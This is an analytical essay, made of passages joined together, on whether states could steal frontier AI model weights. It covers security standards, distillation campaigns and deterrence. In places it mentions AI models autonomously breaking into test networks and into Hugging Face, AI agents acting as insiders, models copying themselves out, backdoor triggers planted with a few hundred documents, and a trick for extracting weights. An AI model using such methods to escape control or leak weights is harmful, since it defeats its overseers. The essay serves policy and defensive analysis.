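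1. The chip creates a secret key inside the sealed area and never releases it.
2. It signs a report on its identity and the software it is running, which the developer checks before sending any weights.
3. The developer sends the weights in a form that only this chip can decrypt.
4. The chip runs only code that the developer has reviewed and signed. It releases the model's answers, but never the weights or the key.

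RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that the right next step was confidential computing, which protects data while it is being processed. The technology was not ready for production in 2024. Nvidia's Blackwell chips now offer a version of it, but Thiergart and colleagues note that parts of the protection still depend on the server's main processor, and that commercial chipmakers do not try to defend against physical attacks.

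A thief might also combine operations that are each allowed. Suppose one operation lets a user choose the numbers that enter a layer of the model, and another returns the numbers that come out. A user who enters a single 1 among zeros gets back one column of the layer's weights, and can repeat this for every column. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, might prevent such attacks because it checks the sequence of operations as well as the code.

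RAND also sketched a stronger defence, a secure weight module, in which the weights would exist only inside tamper-resistant boxes. These boxes could answer requests and fine-tune the model but would have no function for exporting the weights. RAND based the idea on the hardware that protects root keys, and expected every copy of the model that serves customers to run in such boxes. It considered this design far more robust than its other proposals, partly because staff would have fewer settings to get wrong.

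RAND knew of nobody who had built such a module. A frontier model runs on many chips at once, so the modules would have to exchange data very quickly without letting a thief extract it just as quickly. The design is also rough, since RAND specified a casing that meets level 6 of an American federal standard that has only four levels. In July 2026 the industry leaders, officials and other experts whom *AI Security Priorities* surveyed still treated the module as something to develop, ranking it eighth in importance among possible security projects and confidential computing fourth.

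Some actions still need human judgement, such as copying the weights to a new data centre. Thiergart and colleagues want two authorised people to approve these, at least one from the most thoroughly vetted tier of staff. A developer can enforce this by splitting a key so that neither person can unlock the weights alone. But a spy who had taken over two employees' computers could fake both approvals overnight. For changes to the code that handles the weights, RAND therefore adds a delay of at least 24 hours at SL4, so other people have time to notice.

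### Two drafts of a standard

Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of their SL5 standard in March 2026, with 43 controls in ten families. They wrote it as a supplement to a NIST catalogue of controls that many high-security organisations already use. They thank contributors including OpenAI's head of security and several Anthropic staff, though this does not mean that either company has agreed to follow the standard.

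Their isolated network contains smaller "weight enclaves" for the systems that need direct access to the weights. Staff cannot write and run code interactively in an enclave, and must submit it for testing and signing first. Each enclave must fit in one facility, and a physical limit on its connections is supposed to keep the weights in even if the other measures fail. Staff reach the wider network only from shielded rooms, generally without windows, where two authorised people must be present at all times.

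If a transfer between enclaves exceeds the limit, the data has to travel on encrypted drives, which could make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a state, and they speculate about carrying each day's training updates between buildings by hand.

The draft leaves most ordinary controls to later versions and has no specific measures against an AI model that tries to copy itself to outside systems. Its most important omission for this argument is protection for the copies that serve customers, which cannot run on the isolated network. A company that followed the draft exactly would have to protect those copies some other way or not sell access to the model.

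Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out a top-tier state's recruits. They leave open whether the government would have to share information, offer classified contracts or change the law. So RAND still seems right to expect that developers would need government help.

NIST's own draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), is less ambitious. It compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers and lists the additional threats, including model theft, insiders, and flaws in the small controllers that let administrators manage a server remotely even when its operating system is not running. It also describes a "trust dilemma" in shared data centres, where the model's owner, its users and the building's operator all need protection from one another. One remedy it discusses is confidential computing.

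The NIST draft, SP 800-239, covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and staff to a separate project, although these are some of the areas where a state has the biggest advantage over ordinary criminals. Existing data centre standards have a similar weakness. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that, outside classified sites, they rarely recommend enough protection against spies who read a machine's stray electromagnetic signals.

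The NIST draft is voluntary, but the law firm Wiley Rein points out in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that NIST's voluntary publications have often ended up in federal contracts. That could eventually make a version of the draft hard for a large developer to avoid.

### Brundage's case for guarding only the weights

Thiergart and colleagues want to protect a developer's research, software, and models' inputs and outputs as well as its weights. Brundage, by contrast, thinks a developer should guard the weights of its most capable models extremely well and accept that many of its algorithmic secrets will leak. Governments have some control over the computing hardware that a thief would need to use those secrets. Most of that hardware runs models rather than training them, so it still matters a great deal who has the best weights.

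Brundage imagines a data centre whose cables carry only approved kinds of request and answer, up to a set volume each day. Anything else would trigger a review. The developer could make the rules stricter for a dangerous model than for an ordinary one, and would pay skilled teams to keep trying to break in. Brundage writes, "I have yet to see an argument as to why it's impossible." That is a fair challenge to people who make the strong claim that theft is inevitable, though the lack of an argument against the design doesn't show that it would work.

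Brundage also thinks companies should not each have to pay for all this on their own. Governments could fund research on confidential computing and give chipmakers tax credits for bringing it to market sooner. They could also fund free, well-documented software for secure interfaces, which several developers could adapt because they use many of the same tools. He expects some security to get cheaper and more convenient with practice, as happened with single sign-on, which lets staff use one login for many services. Shielded rooms seem less likely to become convenient.

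Brundage's goal is to make a model much more expensive to steal than to recreate. If each attempt costs C and has an independent chance p of succeeding, a state that keeps trying will spend C/p on average to succeed. With RAND's top-priority budget of $1 billion per attempt, that average is $5 billion if p is 20% and $50 billion if p is 2%. A developer whose model would cost $5 billion to recreate therefore needs to get p well below 20%, but not to zero.

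This goal has two problems. A state without enough chips may be unable to recreate the model at any price, so it could rationally spend far more on stealing it than the developer spent on building it. And as models become more expensive to build, a defence that is good enough for one model may be too weak for a successor that costs ten times as much.

### Whether developers would put up with it

Even if these defences work, developers might refuse them. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would rather join a startup than move to rural North Dakota for a secret project. The article, *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, adds that, by some measures, nearly half of the best AI researchers are originally from China. Government-style background checks on many of them might be impossible to complete.

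The supply-chain rules might be even more disruptive than the isolation. At SL4, RAND would allow only reviewed and trusted programs on machines with sensitive access, and it doubts that popular machine-learning platforms would pass, because they depend on so many outside packages. A developer would have to secure those packages or write its own replacements. At SL5, all software would have to come from the company itself or from an extremely reliable source. Nevo notes that a leading developer's code can run to billions of lines, so complying would be an enormous job for a company trying to stay a few months ahead of its rivals.

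Nevo told AI Frontiers that people exaggerate how many staff SL5 would affect. SL5 does not require a whole company to work in a sealed building, because most of the work "would not require direct read access to weights of the full frontier model", so the extreme rules would apply only to small groups.

This is a good answer if the company protects only its weights, as Brundage recommends. It is less convincing for the SL5 standard, which also protects research and software and would put many more people on the isolated network. Researchers who study how a model works internally would probably be hindered most, because their usual tools read the weights freely and the standard bans interactive coding where the weights are. People on both sides are mostly guessing how much either approach would slow a company down, because there is little public evidence.

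The industry group behind the standard hopes to avoid the conflict by letting companies prepare now and decide later. SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* sets a goal of three to six months between the decision and full protection. Preparing interferes much less with daily work, and some of it, such as asking chipmakers for new features, has to start years ahead anyway. But a company that can postpone a painful change has a reason to keep postponing it while its rivals do the same. A spy who learned of the decision would also know that only a few months remained to steal the weights.

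Government money would help more with the cost. Nevo proposes small pilot facilities that run models but do not train them, followed by full-size, government-owned SL5 data centres costing tens of billions of dollars. Under the proposal, American intelligence and military hackers would attack important AI systems every three months, using zero-days and physical break-ins. Tens of billions is a lot to spend on security, but a small fraction of what Anthropic alone has committed to computing power. Money would not stop researchers from refusing to work under strict security rules, though a rule that applied to every leading developer would give them fewer places to go.

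### AI that attacks and AI that repairs

An SL5 facility that opens in 2029 will have to withstand attackers who use the AI available then. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by having them attack simulated company networks. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in three of its ten attempts.

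By December, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both broken into a much harder network, Zero Energy, in every completed run. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the network's designers had strengthened its security controls and had not deliberately left a way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

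AISI ran the test with the model's safeguards switched off and no security team watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The safeguards would make little difference to a state that had its own equally capable model. The missing security team matters more, since people who noticed the attack could have stopped it. But they would have had only a few hours, far less time than defenders usually have against a patient human spy. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

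Models do less well against the hardest real targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security, describes challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of those rated Hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of those rated Elite. For now, AI therefore probably adds more to the speed and number of a top state's attacks than to the quality of its best ones.

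That may not last. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports an AISI estimate from February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Newer models have since exceeded that trend. Even at that earlier rate, the tasks would become more than thirty times longer in two years.

Defenders can use the same models, with the advantage of knowing their own code and network. In Britain, DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) describes government work on using frontier models for cyber defence. Nevo still expects attackers to adopt AI faster, because defenders have to evaluate and approve a new tool before they rely on it. Repairs also take time, and publishing a fix can help attackers find the flaw, as the cheap attacks on Firefox users showed. RAND's SL3 gives a company seven days to install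 critical updates on the systems that run its products, which now looks too long.

How much AI helps the defender depends on how much software there is to defend. Suppose the developer has a 95% chance of finding and fixing each serious flaw before a spy finds it. The chance of fixing every flaw in time is 8% if the system has 50 of them and 86% if it has three. This is a good reason to keep very little software near the weights, as the SL5 standard requires.

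Some SL5 measures also do not depend on winning this race. A better hacking model cannot make a low-capacity cable carry more data, though it might help a spy forge an approval or find a flaw in a chip. So AI probably weakens today's defences, which rely heavily on software, more than it would weaken a finished SL5 facility. AI agents working inside the developer are an exception. Guo and Tomlinson count them as potential insiders, and a company at SL5 would have many of them close to its most valuable research.

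### Which claim this supports

The timetable is the best evidence for premise 4. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but they also cite OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated researchers by 2028. The SL5 Task Force thinks that, on the default path, AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also predicts that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would take years. For at least a year or two, therefore, some of the most valuable weights will probably be protected only by defences that nobody expects to stop a top-priority operation.

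This makes the weak claim considerably more likely but has almost no bearing on the strong one.

The best technical argument for the strong claim concerns models that serve customers. Nevo told AI Frontiers that there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract its weights through the connection. Cryptographers have decades of evidence that a device can use a secret key 100 million times without revealing it, but AI developers have no comparable evidence about model weights. Nobody can yet guarantee that the weights are safe, but that doesn't mean a state could always get them. A developer could also keep its most dangerous model off the internet, though it would lose the revenue from selling it.

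Neither side has a direct test of whether a state could steal an isolated model. Having the NSA try to break into a pilot facility of the kind Nevo proposes would be the first good test.

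## Whether stealing weights is a state's best route

A state that could steal a frontier model still has to decide whether the theft is worth the effort. It can also train models domestically, download free ones, hire researchers, smuggle or rent chips, learn a developer's methods, or let its companies copy a model through distillation. China or its companies already do all of these, so the case for theft depends on how much stolen weights would add.

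| Route | Cost and delay | Main risk | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing weights | Up to $1 billion and several years for a top-priority operation | Exposure, or failure after years of work | A finished model that runs without its developer |
| Distillation | Access fees and fake accounts; weeks to months | Bans and deliberately altered answers | Training data for the copier's own model |
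| Algorithmic secrets | Sometimes a single recruit; slow to apply | Arrest of the source | Methods that improve every later model |
| Hiring | Salaries; years to build a team | Low if legal | Experience that nobody has written down |
| Smuggled or rented chips | Billions of dollars; months | Seizure, prosecution or loss of access | The capacity to train and run any model |
| Open-weight models | Only the chips to run them | Very low | A finished model, usually months behind |
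| Training at home | Hundreds of millions of dollars per run | A disappointing model | A model and the skill to build the next one |

### Copying a model through its answers

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes four ways a company can use a stronger model to train its own. The stronger model can write practice problems with solutions, write out its reasoning for another model to imitate, remove errors from a training set, and grade another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Grading matters most for hard tasks, because only a very capable model can tell, for example, whether someone has correctly rewritten a large program in another language.

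The American government made its fullest accusation in September 2026, when the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They called distillation the core of the companies' AI development and said it made building a frontier model significantly faster and cheaper.

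The agencies published little evidence that outsiders can check, and at least one of their dates is wrong. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic released those models in August and September 2025. The mistake does not refute the main accusation, which Anthropic supports in much more detail.

Anthropic's largest case concerns Alibaba. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic told a Senate committee on 10 June that operators linked to Alibaba had used roughly 25,000 fake accounts to hold about 28.8 million exchanges with its Claude models since 22 April. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) puts the total for May to July at over 151 million, peaking at nearly 3 million a day. The operators added a fixed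 instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning, then used the results to train Alibaba's Qwen models. Anthropic attributes another 23 million exchanges to Moonshot over the same months, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July.

These are large amounts of training data. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that 16 million earlier exchanges with Claude contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. At that rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain about 1.4 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used only 6.4 billion tokens to fine-tune its R1 model on worked examples.

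Nobody knows how much distillation improved the Chinese models. CNAS explains that to find out, researchers would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS infers that distillation must work because companies in such a competitive market would not otherwise spend so much effort on it. This inference is reasonable, but it shows only that distillation helps enough to justify its fairly low cost.

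### The denials and the dispute over theft

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot in July 2026 of "stealing proprietary US technology" to build Kimi K3. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited the company's own architecture (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). Another employee, Randy Xian, noted that Anthropic's Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other AI experts called the accusations political and reckless.

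Xian's joke is a good answer to the claim that K3 is a copy of Fable 5, but distillation could still have helped, because two weeks may be long enough to collect data for the last stages of training. CNAS reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Moonshot could also have used older Claude models for months beforehand.

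The best support for Moonshot comes from Dean Ball, a critic of K3's release who now works on strategy at OpenAI. He objected that the release reduced the returns on frontier models, but he accepted that distillation could not explain K3's performance. His concession is notable because OpenAI has itself accused Chinese companies of distillation. Distillation was probably one of several contributors to K3's performance, a smaller role than the agencies claim but a larger one than Moonshot admits.

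*Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026) reports that China's government also rejected the accusations and insisted that its AI sector had progressed independently. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) covered the June letter for the state newspaper Global Times, to which Alibaba had not responded when the article appeared. The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, as saying that distillation was a common technique and that the allegations were meant to hold China back. Anthropic later named SenseTime as a buyer of other people's conversations with Claude.

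Whether distillation is theft is open to legal dispute. Shen cites experts who say that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. According to CEPA, another Washington think tank, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and more than 20 other companies signed a letter asking policymakers not to confuse distillation with unlawful misappropriation. CNAS replies that using false or stolen credentials to get a model's answers is probably fraud. Both could be right, because getting the answers by fraud is a crime even if distillation itself is legal.

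The legal label makes no difference to predictions about weights, since even a campaign of 151 million exchanges leaves them on the developer's servers.

### What distillation cannot copy

Distillation produces training data, so the copier still needs a decent model of its own and enough chips to train it further. A thief with the weights gets the original model's full ability without this training. The copier also receives only the original's text, not its internal calculations, and American developers increasingly hide the most useful text. Claude's customers now see a summary of its reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. Moonshot and DeepSeek found ways to make the model reconstruct its reasoning, and Anthropic has since added more obstacles.

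A distiller also has trouble copying abilities that a model's safeguards block. Z.ai tried to extract the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because of its safeguards, and Z.ai employees switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model. With the weights, they could have trained the model to stop refusing. But the safeguards give only partial protection. Anthropic found that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the harvested answers contain little about those subjects.

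The developer controls every answer a distiller receives and might deliberately spoil some. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to make subtle changes to answers they suspect a distiller will use. Stolen weights would avoid that problem, but they could contain a hidden trigger that a thief could not easily rule out. Researchers have shown that as few as 250 documents in the training data are enough to plant one.

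Distillers also expose their activity to the developer whose model they query. Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude. One user, probably linked to China's army, submitted surveillance records to what they thought was Moonshot's own model, Kimi, and Anthropic could read them. An intelligence service planning an attack would much rather run the model on its own machines. It can do that with stolen weights, but also with an open-weight model, so secrecy alone is a weak reason to steal.

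### Why know-how may be the better prize

For a country with strong engineers, a developer's methods may be worth more than any one of its models. They are also easier to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 kinds of attack on algorithmic secrets. They added six of these, such as reading over a researcher's shoulder, because people can reveal methods in conversation or on a screen. Their experts thought even amateurs could manage several of the 44, such as using exposed passwords or getting information from former employees.

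The most valuable methods can also be explained very briefly. Workshop participants told RAND that an idea as important as the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, could leak in an overheard phone call. A limit on outgoing data strict enough to delay the theft of a compressed model by more than a year would not prevent such a leak.

Methods also keep their value longer than a stolen model does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023 that found better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that pace, a state that learned two years' worth of unpublished methods could do eight times as much with the same chips. China's developers are only months behind, so they have much less to learn. Six months' worth of methods would let them do about 1.7 times as much, and rivals might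 soon discover some of the same methods independently.

China can also gain know-how legally. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and interned at Google Brain and Meta, then turned down a job at Apple and returned to China. Andrew Lohn, who leads research on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also described less friendly methods to a congressional commission on China. His testimony, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), mentions recruitment programmes that tempt researchers to China and campaigns that coerce them.

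Lohn expects know-how to become easier to steal by hacking. Companies are writing down their procedures and experience for AI agents to use, so knowledge that was once only in employees' heads is now also in files. This matters most for technologies like lithography machines, where China has obtained documents but been held back by a lack of practical experience. It could also help a rival AI developer that steals training code but doesn't know why its runs keep failing.

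The best target therefore depends on the thief. China has the engineers and data to use a new training method, so it could gain more from spying on a developer's research meetings for a year than from stealing one model. North Korea has no comparable AI industry, so a finished model would be much more useful to it than a training method, which would be of little use unless North Korea could sell it.

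### How chips limit what a thief gains

Whichever route a state takes, it needs chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that tighter American restrictions would leave the United States with about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Anthropic supports such restrictions and competes with Chinese developers, so it has an interest in these figures being believed. Chinese executives have also complained about the chip shortage.

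Smuggling and renting make up some of the difference. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models in rented data centres in Southeast Asia. A state would probably hesitate to put stolen weights in a rented data centre abroad, where the operator might notice them or a foreign court might order a search.

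How much the shortage matters depends on what the thief wants to do with the model. If a server with eight suitable chips costs $300,000, the $2.5 billion would buy about 67,000 chips. At forty chips per copy, which a model the size of Kimi K3 might need, they could run nearly 1,700 copies, each handling many requests at once. That would be plenty for a hacking unit but too few for a company with hundreds of millions of customers.

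A shortage of chips would also make it harder for a lagging state to overtake the developer by using a stolen model to speed up AI research, as Banerjee imagines. The model could suggest experiments, but the state would need chips to run them. If the developer had eleven times as many chips, it could run far more copies of the same model and test far more of their ideas. The state's research would speed up, but it could still fall further behind. Stolen weights would therefore be much more dangerous in the hands of a state with nearly as many chips as the developer than in the hands of one short of chips.

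### Models that nobody outside can try

Lohn told the commission in April 2026 that China's motives for stealing AI had until recently been limited. American companies are racing to build the most capable systems, while China, in Lohn's view, is trying to get its models used as widely as possible. Free models that are good enough serve that purpose well. China also blocks American AI services, and the American commerce secretary had said a week earlier that China had not bought any of the chips the United States had recently allowed it to buy. A government this wary of foreign technology might not want to depend on a stolen American model, even though nobody could switch it off.

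Lohn gave several reasons why the motive to steal weights is growing. The best models have started to give their users an advantage in hacking. AI companies also hold lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws, which would be very useful to a spy, though a spy could steal a list without stealing any weights. Lohn also said that if China wants to know what Claude Mythos Preview can do, "they have to steal it," because Anthropic had not released the model to the public.

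That is slightly overstated, because Anthropic had given selected partners access to Mythos Preview. The contractors who misused it had only a key for sending requests, and a spy with a partner's login could learn a good deal about the model in the same way. But restricted access seems to make distillation harder. By September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, while Chinese companies were harvesting millions of responses from its public models.

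Lohn's argument becomes stronger if developers keep their best models to themselves. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the matter described the internal debates, including whether to reserve future frontier models for the companies' own use. Some of what these models can do is public, since one helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot query. If the companies do withhold their best models, free and distilled models could fall much further behind, which would make the best weights more valuable to steal.

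Withholding a model from sale would also make its weights easier to protect, because a model with no customers can stay on an isolated network. This only helps if the developer does isolate it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased, and they could not have broken in from a properly isolated network. A developer would be worst off if it kept a model too dangerous to sell on a network no better protected than the ones it uses for its products.

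### Whether the alternatives replace theft

A sensible state would value stolen weights only by how much they improve on the best model it could get another way. At $1 billion per attempt and a 20% chance of success, each success costs $5 billion on average, so the stolen model would have to be worth at least $5 billion more than the alternative. This seems unlikely for most public models, because China can download a similar model within months and improve it by distillation. But the gain could be well over $5 billion for an unreleased model that is far ahead of anything on sale.

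Premise 1, that the weights are worth a top-priority effort, is therefore poorly supported for most released models and fairly well supported for the best unreleased ones. But the weak claim does not require a top-priority effort. A $10 million operation with a 10% chance of success would cost an average of $100 million per success, which is about what Banerjee guesses some countries would pay for a stolen frontier model. Operations of that size might well be enough against developers at or just below SL3.

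Premise 5 claims in part that easier routes will not stop states from stealing weights. This is probably right for China. CNAS describes chips, espionage and distillation as three approaches that China pursues together, and they rely on largely different people. Companies run the distillation campaigns, whereas an intelligence service would steal the weights. The government's "likely awareness" of the campaigns does not mean that it has told its spies not to steal weights. The routes can also support one another, since smuggled chips would make stolen weights more useful, and stolen methods would help engineers run and improve the models.

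Russia and North Korea may be able to rely more on alternatives to theft. Both can download Chinese models that trail the best public ones by only a few months, and neither is likely to have enough chips to make full use of a better model. Either might still want an unreleased model for hacking, which requires running relatively few copies.

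## Political costs, attribution and deterrence

A state might choose not to steal weights even if they would be worth more to it than any alternative. The victim's government could find out and retaliate. The operation could also use up things the state needs elsewhere, such as an agent who took years to place, or a zero-day that becomes useless against every target once the vendor patches it. These risks bear on the other half of premise 5, that fear of the consequences will not deter states, but they don't affect the strong claim.

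The loss of a zero-day is fairly easy to price. In 2023 Operation Zero, a Russian company that buys unpublished flaws, offered up to $20 million for a set that would let its customers take over an iPhone or an Android phone. That is twice the budget of an OC4 operation, but only 2% of the $1 billion available to a top-priority one. AI that finds flaws quickly gives a state less reason to save the ones it has, because they are easier to replace and others may soon find and fix them. A human agent inside a frontier developer would be much harder to replace.

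### What a threat of punishment requires

Punishment can deter a theft only if the victim's government is likely to notice it, trace it to a state, and respond in a way that hurts the state enough. Let s be the chance that the theft succeeds, G the value of the weights to the state, and C the cost of the operation, including the agents and tools it may lose. Let q be the chance that the state gets punished and P the cost of that punishment. A state that simply compares expected gains and losses will hold back if

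q × P > s × G − C

Suppose the government has a 30% chance of noticing the theft, a 70% chance of tracing a theft it has noticed, and a 50% chance of punishing one it has traced. The overall chance of punishment, q, is then 10.5%, and a state that expects to gain $1 billion after costs will go ahead unless the punishment would cost it more than about $9.5 billion. If all three chances are 90%, a punishment of $1.4 billion is enough to deter it.

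Theft by silent copying is hard to attribute, punish politically or deter, because the developer still has its file and may notice nothing. A government can sometimes learn of a theft from a source on the thief's side, but it can't count on having one. In 1981 and 1982 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer, gave France about 4,000 documents on the Soviet Union's theft of Western technology, and France expelled 47 Soviet officials in 1983.

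The developer also has to tell the government what it knows. The New York Times reported that OpenAI did not tell the FBI about the 2023 break-in to its messaging system because it believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign state. According to *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood 2026), a paper for the America First Policy Institute, security staff at AI companies say their employers discourage them from telling policymakers about serious weaknesses. The paper also repeats a report that insiders believe states regularly steal frontier weights. Nobody has published evidence for this, but if it is true, several thefts have already gone without public punishment.

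Investigators trace a theft by comparing the attackers' software, servers and habits with those in earlier cases, but attackers can forge these clues. The Russian hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics planted clues pointing to North Korea, though researchers eventually recognized them as false. A recruited employee may not know which country they worked for. A government that is sure of the culprit may also not want to reveal how it knows. In 2015 the Obama administration chose not to publicly accuse China of the Office of Personnel Management theft, partly for this reason. It could still have threatened China privately, which requires less proof than a public accusation.

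### Whether the 2015 agreement worked

The best evidence that pressure can change what a state steals also comes from 2015. In May 2014, US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking companies, and by August 2015 American officials were preparing sanctions on Chinese firms that had profited from cyber theft. That September, Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets to give its own companies a competitive advantage.

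In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that break-ins by 72 groups with suspected links to China had dropped by about 90% in two years. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and FireEye thought that Xi's reorganisation of the army and the public exposure of Chinese hackers had contributed. FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, so some of the drop may reflect hackers hiding better. Another security company, CrowdStrike, said it had detected hackers linked to China trying to break into an American company the day after the agreement was announced.

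The theft later resumed, after much of the work had apparently passed from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were more careful. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. A month later prosecutors charged two men with working alongside the ministry to break into companies that manage other firms' networks. American pressure therefore probably reduced commercial theft for a year or two, which is useful when a model leads for only a few months.

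The agreement might not have covered model weights, because it excluded spying for national security. If the ministry copied a model for its own hackers, it could say it had kept its promise, and outsiders would struggle to show that no Chinese company had benefited.

Governments generally tolerate that kind of spying because they all do it. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, said of the OPM theft, "You have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did," and added that the United States would not have hesitated to do the same. But in 2021 the United States expelled ten Russian officials and imposed sanctions, partly because of the SolarWinds hack, which as far as anyone knows was espionage and not sabotage. Washington would probably not tolerate the theft of a model it considered vital either.

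### Punishing people and companies

Most public punishments fall on individuals. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, calls indictments "fundamentally reactive" because they come after the spy has got in. Arnold cites a former FBI director's statement that the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence investigation every 12 hours, which gives little reason to think earlier prosecutions had deterred many people. A suspect who stays in China is also nearly impossible to try. American prosecutors were able to convict Xu Yanjun only because Xu travelled to Belgium.

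Even a conviction in a US court can be partly overturned. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed the economic espionage charges on which a jury had convicted Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, and sentenced him to 12 months in prison. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal. A year in prison might deter another engineer, but it does almost no harm to the Chinese state.

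### The Harris brothers' case for retaliation

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI think the United States can deter theft without perfect security, which they consider out of reach. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Securing Superintelligence*, a podcast interview about their report, Edouard Harris describes how a national AI project might do it:

1. The project puts American intelligence staff on site, and they collect information on China's attempts to attack it.
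2. It builds enough security that a successful attack would take a large effort.
3. An effort of that size creates activity that American intelligence can see.
4. The United States threatens to retaliate for what it sees.

His extreme example is a cruise missile. No data centre can stop one, but everybody would know who had fired it.

Deterrence is a good answer to the claim that imperfect security makes theft inevitable, because it only requires defences that make a theft conspicuous. It works less well against small operations, such as recruiting one engineer to copy the weights onto a drive, which don't take the sort of effort that satellites and intercepted messages reveal. AI also reduces the number of people a state needs for a hacking operation, so fewer people might give it away.

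The brothers doubt that the threat is credible yet. They say China has planted back doors in electrical transformers used in the American grid and could switch off power in a crisis, while the United States has no comparable leverage over Chinese infrastructure. Edouard Harris says the United States has some ways to retaliate but is "not where we need to be". Jeremie Harris adds that states use the smallest capability that will work, to keep the rest secret. That secrecy makes the threat harder to believe, because a rival has not seen the capabilities behind it.

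### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a different kind of deterrence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They are less worried about theft than about one state using AI to dominate the others or losing control of it. If a state began a project that risked either outcome, they argue, rivals would sabotage it before it succeeded, and states that expect this will not begin one. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

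Their example of how a conflict might escalate begins with states spying on a developer's messages, devices and buildings. States then turn to covert sabotage, which includes stealing model weights as well as quietly spoiling training runs. The later stages are open cyberattacks on data centres, missile strikes on them, and wider hostilities. Theft is therefore a fairly mild action against a threatening project in this example.

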